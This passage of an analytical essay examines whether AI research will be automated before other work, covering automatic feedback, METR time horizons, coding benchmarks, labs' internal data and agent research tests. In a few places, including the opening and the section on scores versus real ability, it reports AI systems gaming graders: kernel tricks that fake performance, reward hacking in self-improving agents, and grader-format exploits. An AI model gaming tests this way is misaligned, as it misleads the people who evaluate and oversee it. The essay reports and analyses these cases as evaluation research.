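The kernel tricks show that a model can fake high performance on capabilities, contrary to what Lermen suggests. Some safety work can also be scored automatically. Lermen mentions a benchmark for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem. Automatic scoring is possible when somebody has found a good way to measure progress on a question. This has happened for more questions in capability research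 than in safety research, so "AI R&D" may be automated quite unevenly. Deciding what to measure is also part of the research job, and it has no automatic score.

### Other fields with automatic checks

Automatic feedback helps to explain why AI research might be automated early, but several other fields have it as well.

Formal mathematics has the best feedback of any field, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. The result doesn't depend on a random seed, researchers don't have to extrapolate from small cases to large ones, and a wrong proof can't pass by luck. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove. Based on feedback alone, we should expect theorem proving to be automated before AI research, and AI's recent run of new proofs is consistent with that.

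Chip designers can simulate a circuit to check its outputs and estimate its speed and power use. Like AI researchers, they have quick but approximate tests and a slow, expensive final test, because making the chip takes months.

Trading results are very noisy, which makes it hard to tell whether a strategy works, even though profit is easy to compute and a program can test a strategy on decades of past prices in minutes. Suppose a strategy beats the market by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%. At the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, it takes (2.8 × 10 / 5)² ≈ 31 years of results to distinguish this from luck. Traders can't rerun history to get more data, as AI researchers can by repeating small experiments with new random seeds. And when traders test thousands of strategies on the same past prices, many will do well by luck.

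AI research has a clear advantage over biology in the feedback it gets. Cells take days to grow and clinical trials take years, and Chan and colleagues expect that progress in biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

The comparison with ordinary office work is less clear. Bookkeeping software can check at once that the accounts balance, but not that each expense is in the right category. A marketing plan has no quick check. Programmers outside AI companies can use unit tests just as programmers inside them do. So automatic feedback gives AI research an advantage over biology and much office work, but not over mathematics or software engineering in general.

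### Better scores or better AI

Some critics think this kind of feedback mostly produces better scores. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI system improving itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would only appear to become more capable in general. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed points out that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

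Zeng and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this view. They audited the largest gains reported for agents with self-improving instructions. Adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced about 90% of the gain. Often the sentence just told the agent to use the only answer format the grader accepted. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

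DeepSeek's results also suggest that models improve mainly at what the reward measures. The stage of R1's training that focused on reasoning raised its AIME score from 59% to 74%. Its score on one benchmark of how well people would like its answers rose from 50.1 to 55.8, but its score on another fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Both scores improved a lot only when DeepSeek later trained the model on a wider range of data and added rewards for helpfulness.

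Some evidence points the other way. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote the software around an agent and selected new versions by a numerical grade. When the researchers tested successive versions on kernel tasks not used in the selection, reward hacking had declined, even though one would expect the agents to get better at gaming grades. The researchers couldn't identify which changes were responsible, so it is hard to know whether this would happen elsewhere. Karpathy's 11% speed-up is a more straightforward case of a gain that carried over to a model the agent hadn't worked on.

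The objection is strongest when the score stands in for something else, such as a benchmark meant to predict whether users will find a model helpful, and much weaker when the score is close to what the lab wants. AI research has unusually many measures of the second kind. For example, a kernel that gives correct results in half the time saves money, and a training recipe that reaches the same loss with less compute is a real improvement if it also works at scale.

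Reed doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, because most other skills need practice in the real world and companies lack the data for it. He treats coding as the obvious exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. If he is right, AI could take over much of AI research before companies have collected the data needed to automate other jobs, which is the order that Chan and colleagues expect.

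## Why coding became the strongest field for language models

Coding, Reed's exception, is also the clearest case of AI improving much faster in one field than in most others. People have proposed at least six causes, and comparing coding with other fields can test them. A cause isn't enough by itself if another field shares it and still lags, and it isn't necessary if a field without it does well.

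### How far coding has come

Each problem in SWE-bench comes from the history of a real open-source project. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the developers fixed the bug, and must write a fix. A program then runs the project's tests, including some that fail unless the bug is fixed. When SWE-bench came out in late 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems, according to Clark in *Import AI 455*. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%. The two scores aren't quite comparable because the later one is for SWE-bench Verified, whose problems people had checked for unclear reports and unfair tests.

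A score near 100% has little room to rise, so it can't separate newer models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty in human working time instead. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long successful attempts take. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human times. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an agent takes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

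The curve is a logistic function, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also applies to other fields:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks, *β* averaged about 0.6. At that value, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of success on a 16-hour task, 35% on a 32-hour task, and 80% on a task of a little over 3 hours.

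*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the horizons up to Claude Opus 4.6, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic) gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has the newest measurements, for which METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the result for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

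| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The values for 2026 are rough. METR's suite had 228 tasks before the latest additions, and METR (2026) counted only 31 that take people 8 hours or longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR (2026) also found that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

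The growth rate of the time horizons is much more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

However, the same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. The tenfold jump from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore easier than it looks, while the later jump from 40 minutes to 12 hours was a large one.

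### Fields level with coding and fields behind it

In early 2025, coding wasn't ahead of every other field. METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, and those for contest mathematics and multiple-choice science questions were in the same range as those for software, roughly 50 to 200 minutes. These horizons were all doubling every two to six months. The horizon for a mock version of the AIME doubled about every three months, slightly faster than that for METR's own software tasks.

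Language models were far behind at using a computer the way an office worker does, by clicking through programs and websites. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or a couple of minutes at most. On OSWorld, one benchmark of such work, people succeeded on about 73% of tasks and typically needed less than two minutes. Epoch AI put the best systems at a little over 40%. But computer use was improving about as fast as coding, so METR described it as about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling around every 20 months.

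These comparisons are noisy because METR often had only a model's overall score on a benchmark and had to assume a value for *β*. The benchmarks also leave out most of the economy. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. The evidence shows coding well ahead of computer use and driving and level with contest mathematics, but coding has not been properly compared with most other jobs.

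### Public code, automatic tests and text

Programmers have published an enormous amount of their work, including the kind of drafts and corrections that accountants mostly keep private. Version control software stores every change, usually with a note explaining it. On sites such as GitHub, the record often includes the bug report, a first attempt at a fix, a reviewer's objections and the version the reviewer accepted. A model trained on these records can learn how people repair programs as well as what finished programs look like.

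Law has a similar public record, because courts publish their judgments and appeal courts explain at length what lower courts got wrong. Yet agents came late to legal work. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly business users of Codex, its coding agent, has grown 108-fold in legal work since February, compared with fivefold in engineering, and growth that fast is possible only from a very small base. Contest mathematics has a much smaller public record than code, but R1-Zero made its large gains there without imitating worked answers. Public code probably mattered most at the start, because pre-training on it gave models the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs.

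The second proposed cause is that most serious software comes with tests, which gave AI companies a large supply of ready-made verifiable rewards. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, and that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. Contest mathematics, where a program can also check the answer, improved alongside coding.

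Automatic checking does not fully explain which tasks models do well. Programs can check whether an agent using a computer has changed a spreadsheet or booked the right flight. OSWorld's tasks have such checks, but agents still did poorly on those tasks in 2025. Models have also become good at some things that no program can score. Anthropic's examples include explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles.

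A third explanation is that a program consists entirely of text, which is what language models read and write. But results on computer use suggest that working in text isn't enough to produce long horizons. OSWorld, which shows the agent pictures of a screen, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, gives the agent the text that underlies each page, yet horizons there were about as short.

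Philosophy is all text too. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR recently had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. Video isn't text, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, correctly answered 67% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

### Users, customers and the labs' own priorities

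The people who build coding agents also program all day, so they quickly notice an agent's mistakes. Anthropic tracks how often its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it, and the rate has fallen steadily for a year. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the share of sessions that succeeded without corrections rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded.

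Outside users also provide corrections. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a sample of individual Codex users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their requests. About a quarter had delegated at least one task that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. When these users reject a change or ask for another attempt, OpenAI can learn where its agent fails.

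Tesla's drivers also correct the car whenever they take the wheel, yet self-driving improved slowly, so frequent correction is evidently not enough, at least for work in the physical world. It isn't necessary either, since models got very good at contest problems, which hardly anybody solves for a living.

Programmers were also early customers. GitHub has sold Copilot, a tool that completes code as the programmer types, since 2022. Early sales gave companies a reason to keep improving their models at code, but much of the demand for agents seems to have come after the models became capable. Axios dates the broad shift to agents to the beginning of 2026, when the best SWE-bench Verified scores were already over 80%. Demand also doesn't explain the differences between fields well. Managers and nurses earn a great deal in total, so automating their work should be lucrative, but models haven't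 made a similar jump in ability there. They have become good at contest mathematics, which has almost no paying customers.

The last proposed cause is that AI companies chose to prioritize coding. *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding*, a forum post from 2025, argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI R&D first. Until that effort slows down, the post argues, the only reason to automate anything else is to earn or raise money. On this view, the only competent agents of 2025 were coding agents because a small industry can't have many priorities. Teachers and novelists would notice little for a while and then see their work automated rather abruptly.

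If this is right, coding is ahead partly because companies are racing to automate AI R&D, and the same effort should help with the rest of the research job. But companies want agents with good research judgement at least as much as they want good coders, and they don't have such agents yet. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Language models also translate very well, although translation was never these companies' main goal. Other professions haven't had to wait until AI research is finished, either. OpenAI's figures show 41-fold growth in Codex users in sales and in recruiting, and 26-fold growth in marketing.

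Contest mathematics is the most useful comparison for judging all six causes. It has a smaller public record than coding, few daily users and almost no market, yet progress in it kept pace with progress in coding through early 2025. Both fields use text and allow automatic checking. Computer use and philosophy each have only one of these features in full, and models lag in both. The combination of text and automatic checking is therefore the best-supported explanation, though two or three fields are a small sample, and AI companies also gave mathematics a lot of attention.

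### How much of this is flattering measurement

Whitfill and colleagues (March 2026) had project maintainers review AI-written SWE-bench solutions and found, as Reed noted, that the maintainers would turn down almost half of those that pass the tests. Tests check what the code does, but maintainers also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project. Programmers normally get comments on a rejected change and try again, so some of these solutions were probably one revision away from acceptance.

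In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. The exposure during training is a side effect of using public code, which taught models to program but also contains the benchmark's answers. Once most scores are above 80%, further gains may reflect better memorization of those answers.

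FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades a code change on whether a maintainer would accept it into the project. In Anthropic's comparison that November, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. That is far below 93.9%, but the problems differ as well as the grading.

METR's tasks have a similar weakness. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a program can score them. METR compares them to work for a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead.

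Records from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between predicted and actual success rates. By the formula above, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90% of 3-hour tasks and 84% of 6-hour tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October, without help, its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rates were up from 23% and 13% in March, though researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated. The comparison with the formula is loose because some of the tasks may have been impossible and not all were coding tasks.

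Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index. At 80% reliability, these were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated figures aren't METR's own measurements. METR's 80% horizons are also especially sensitive to the choice of curve, which can double them, but a doubling is too small to explain a factor of 33.

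All this lowers the estimate of how good AI is at coding, but it has less effect on the estimate of coding's lead, because stricter grading would lower scores in other fields too. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Coding's lead would shrink only if coding benchmarks overstate models' ability more than other benchmarks do. They might, since companies train models hardest on tasks that a program can grade.

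### The coding in AI research

Of the six phases in Epoch AI's list, Build is almost entirely code. Run and Analyze also involve a lot of it, because researchers write scripts to start experiments, find faults and plot results. Decide, Design and Communicate involve much less.

Anthropic divides the work into engineering and research. In engineering, people now give Claude a goal and no longer need to supply the method. In research, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It is much worse at choosing goals in either area. OpenAI described a similar division of labor in September 2026, with people still setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue.

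Clark thinks AI progress depends mostly on engineering. In his account, the field usually advances when people scale up a system, see what breaks, and fix it. Ideas like the transformer are rare, so an uncreative AI system could still advance the field, only more slowly. He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but he is less sure about research.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. These results are hard to reconcile with "perhaps all". Writing some of a frontier lab's code is evidently much harder for agents than monitoring an experiment. One likely reason is that few people outside these labs have written such code, so models have fewer public examples to learn from.

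Other tasks require code but depend mainly on other skills. In METR's latest tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models can surely write the code for an evaluation, but they lacked a good idea of what to measure.

The lead in coding therefore gives AI R&D a head start over jobs that involve little code, such as teaching or nursing. The head start is larger for research engineers than for the people who choose the experiments. Like automatic feedback, it gives AI R&D no advantage over ordinary software development. A web developer spends at least as much of the day on code, and most of it is of a kind that is common in public code. If coding were the only factor, web development should be automated before AI research.

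## What AI companies know about their own work

Web developers write much the same kinds of code as AI researchers, but they don't train the models, so an AI company that wants to automate web development has to find out how other firms work. The company already has its own research on its servers and employs the people who did it. Chan and colleagues call the data and expertise that AI companies have on their own workflows "unmatched". Outsiders can't easily check this because the companies publish little about what they train on, though the companies have described a good deal of what they record.

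### From records to training material

A lab's computers record most research work automatically. Anthropic keeps every change to its code, and a copy of Claude now reviews each one before it goes in. The company also knows which bugs caused past incidents on claude.ai, and when it ran the automated reviewer on the old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs. OpenAI counts how many experiments its researchers run and uses a classifier to assess whether agents did what researchers asked and how often a person had to step in.

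A lab could use such records for training or testing in several ways:

| Record | What a lab could make from it |
|---|---|
| Accepted code change | A coding task: restore the earlier code, describe the change, and run tests on the agent's version |
| Reviewer's comments | A reviewing task: show a model the change and compare its objections with the reviewer's |
| Incident report | A diagnosis task: supply the code and logs from the time, and check whether the agent finds the known cause |
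| Agent session with a correction | A preference: treat the researcher's correction as better than the agent's own step |
| Experiment log | A forecasting question: ask which of two ideas scored higher |

Preferences are useful because they need no program to check the answer. Suppose an agent restarts a stalled training run, and the researcher stops it and says to look at the data first. The lab can store the two steps as a pair and train a reward model to score the researcher's step higher. The usual formula for the probability that the researcher's step is better is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is its score minus the score of the agent's step. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the researcher's choices more probable.

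Labs should have plenty of these pairs. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. But some interventions only supply information the agent lacked, and a lab would have to separate those from real corrections.

Sessions that went well can also serve as examples for a model to imitate. In a lot of research work, good attempts are easy to get but hard to grade. Imitation is more practical in such cases, according to Epoch AI's 2026 FAQ on reinforcement learning environments, for which Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers.

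### What the companies have described

The published examples are mostly tests. In its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a report on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI explains how it made coding tasks from code changes its employees had written. The tasks resemble SWE-bench problems, but people wrote the descriptions and the hidden tests, so the code history alone wasn't enough to make them.

The same system card describes 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The agent receives code and files from the affected run and must explain what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that some of these problems later proved impossible to solve under the test's conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on a newer test of 41 real bugs from internal experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI also used more than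 54,000 internal agent tasks in a simulation that checked the new model for misbehaviour.

Anthropic also built a test from internal sessions, comparing the next steps its models suggested with the ones its researchers chose. A company has good reason to keep such material out of training, because the test could otherwise lose its value, as SWE-bench Verified did. It is much less clear what either company does with the rest of its records.

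Meta openly tried to collect training data from its staff. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the company was installing software on US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Its chief technology officer described in a memo a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it.

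More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's employee tracking programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared it would help replace them. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recordings, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the pause on 22 June. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

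A lab can't always use its employees' data as freely as it might like. Meta's reason for recording its employees also counts somewhat against the claim that AI research might be automated before most other work. Meta told staff that models were already very good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. The recordings were meant to teach those skills, which nearly every office job needs. AI companies also employ recruiters, accountants and lawyers, and could record their work in the same way.

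### Learning from past experiments

Experiment logs could be especially valuable because agents are still weak at choosing what to try. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn from past results which ideas will work, using published conference papers in place of a lab's private logs.

Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. They never paired methods from different papers, since differences in the set-up could explain the result. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. They collected 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included an idea published after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their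 main model, GPT-4.1. Students checked the test pairs against the papers, and over four rounds the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 to pick the winner from descriptions that left out the results. The finished system also searched for related older papers and read their summaries. It was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the training. Training the model on its own written reasoning didn't help.

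The 52% is a little better than it looks, because the researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the prediction as wrong unless the two answers agreed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts to predict 45 of the pairs, all about language models, with five experts voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs, or 49%, and the system on 29, or 64%. The best experts on each topic, chosen after the results were known, were right on 27. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system runs from about 50% to 78%. The experts spent nine minutes on each prediction, and the ideas weren't their own, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a lab's staff choose among projects they know.

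The last test used unpublished ideas, and the system got 21 of 33 pairs right. That could still be luck, but the test shows why a lab's own logs might be valuable. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the 35 ideas used in the test, or about 3,600 hours in all, whereas a lab gets such results as a by-product of its normal work. Its logs also include many failures that nobody would publish, so it could probably build a larger and more representative training set.

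However, Wen and colleagues work at universities, and they used public papers and a model that OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) did something similar with public leaderboards, and its small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models. Neither study tested whether following the predictions speeds up research. Both suggest that AI research has an advantage over law or marketing because AI researchers publish tables of which approach worked better, which people in those fields rarely do. No company has shown how much its private records add to this public record.

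### What it costs to buy

For other kinds of work, AI companies can buy training material. Suppliers sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces (such as a copy of a spreadsheet program) with tasks and a way to grade them. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 a task. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

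These prices are lower than the cost of using the tasks in training. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task. On that estimate, getting a task for free would cut the combined cost of buying and using it by 8% for a $200 task and 45% for a $2,000 one. A lab that made tasks from its own records would save less, since somebody would still have to write the instructions and tests.

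The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. A billion dollars would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each. Barber and Denain found that business software was a major area of growth, with tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. The market is therefore helping to automate ordinary office work as well as research.

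Good environments are harder to buy. The interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but that managing them and checking their work was hard. Contractors may have a chatbot write the tasks, and many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. An AI researcher can quickly tell whether a research task resembles her own job, but not whether a tax task resembles an accountant's. Barber and Denain list direct expertise among the reasons labs make some environments themselves, along with secrecy and avoiding suppliers' margins. This is probably the best support for the claim about expertise.

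Labs can get some of the knowledge they lack by working with companies that have it. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling for biology, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Other companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon, for example, blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent. But a lab doesn't need anyone else's permission to use an agent on its own code.

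Labs also learn how outside programmers work from how they use the labs' agents. Anthropic analysed sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Such data reduces AI research's advantage over other programming, at least where users let the company train on their sessions.

### Go and protein structure

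AI has sometimes reached the top of a field without insiders' data or expertise. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Its developers weren't professional players. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

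DeepMind was a newcomer to protein structure when it first entered the field's main prediction contest in 2018. Two years later, its AlphaFold 2 system predicted most of the contest's structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. DeepMind had trained it mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling for decades.

Exact rules and a clear winner made up for the developers' lack of experience in Go, and a large public archive and a blind test did the same in protein research. In AI research, tasks such as speeding up a kernel come closest to having these advantages, so inside knowledge probably matters least for them.

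A company's private records should matter more for code that only a few companies write, such as the complex inference code on which most attempts by OpenAI's agents still fail. The company has its own code and a history of how engineers fixed it, and can test new versions. These records could give AI research a lead over other fields in automating this kind of work. They could be even more valuable for choosing projects and interpreting strange results, which have neither a reliable score nor much public data, but the records cover those activities least well.

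### Gaps in the records

An experiment log may show that a researcher abandoned an idea but not whether she found a flaw in it, ran out of chips or lost interest. A model trained on the log could wrongly learn that the idea was bad. Similarly, an accepted code change doesn't show the alternatives the team discussed and rejected.

Working with agents may fill some of these gaps, because researchers have to type instructions and objections they might once have kept to themselves. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, probably because they now ask agents instead. But a researcher who tells an agent to try a lower learning rate may not explain why.

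Records of the biggest decisions are also scarce, because frontier training runs are so long that a lab running them one after another would finish at most four a year. Wen and colleagues needed 6,000 comparisons to reach 77% accuracy, and no lab will have nearly that many frontier runs to learn from.

Labs have far more records of small experiments than of frontier runs, but these are an imperfect substitute. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and operate a frontier run.

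## Tests of AI agents on research tasks with a fixed score

Anthropic runs a similar training-speed test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. People choose the goal and the measure beforehand, so Claude's job is to search for faster code by rewriting it, running it, timing it and trying again. Anthropic expects a skilled person to need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Clark lists the results up to April 2026, and Data Science Dojo gives the June figure.

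| Date | Model | Average speed-up | New time for a run that took an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× | 21 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 3.6 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× | 2 minutes |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52× | 69 seconds |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× | 52 seconds |

The human figure is for reaching 4×, and a person with more time would get further. Speed-ups multiply, so 52× is equivalent to nearly three fourfold speed-ups (4^2.85). If each took a person as long as the first, reaching 52× would take 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take longer, because the easy gains come first.

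The speed-up also depends on how slow the starting code was. Engineers at frontier labs have already spent years speeding up their real training code, so an agent can speed it up far less. Karpathy's agent, for example, made his larger model train only 11% faster. Although Claude had passed the human mark on this task long before, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, judged that in AI R&D the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

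### Reproducing papers and winning medals

In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper. It must install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The human baseline is that the paper's authors once got the code to work. When the benchmark came out in September 2024, the best agent scored 21.5% on the hardest tasks. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. Reproducing a result is a routine part of research, but the right answer already exists, so success depends more on persistence with awkward software than on new ideas.

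MLE-bench has a tougher human baseline. OpenAI built it from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a set problem. An agent's score is the share of competitions in which its entry would have won at least a bronze medal, which in a large competition means finishing in the top 10%. The best agent scored 16.9% in October 2024 and 64.4% in February 2026. Kaggle winners often publish their solutions, so the models' training data may include some of them. The competitions also resemble the work of data scientists at banks and hospitals at least as much as the work of a frontier lab, so the scores are evidence that AI can do machine learning in general.

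METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is a fairer comparison because people and agents did the same seven research engineering tasks under the same time limits. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The 2024 agents worked quickly but gained little from extra time, while more recent agents have kept improving their results for days.

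### Post-training a model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger part of the research job. An agent receives a small base model, one that has only been pre-trained, and tries to raise its score on a benchmark. The agent has ten hours, one GPU and internet access, but no training data or starter code. Agents repeat this for every combination of four base models and seven benchmarks. The human baseline is the official version of each model, post-trained by the company that made it.

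In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. It found a public dataset, filtered out anything that resembled the test questions, and started training on 203,000 examples. The training run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training and fixed an error caused by a missing file. With 48 minutes left, it started a final training run that went through 30,000 examples twice. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0% to 37%, and using Claude cost $4.62.

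The overall score gives each benchmark a weight of 1 / (official score − base score), so a benchmark counts for more if human post-training raised the score on it less. One point on the AIME mathematics competition counts about three times as much as one point on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software with the right inputs. The newest results come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper from several Chinese universities and Alibaba. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over the four models.

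| Benchmark | Base model | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, November 2026 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (calling software) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
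| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

In March, the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the base and official models. In April, Clark put the best agents at 25% to 28%. By November, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% of the gap, though it was no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

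Some of this gain is easy to get. Base models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, which is why they score 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raises the weighted average to 18.1%. The best agent in March scored only five points above that, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 points above it.

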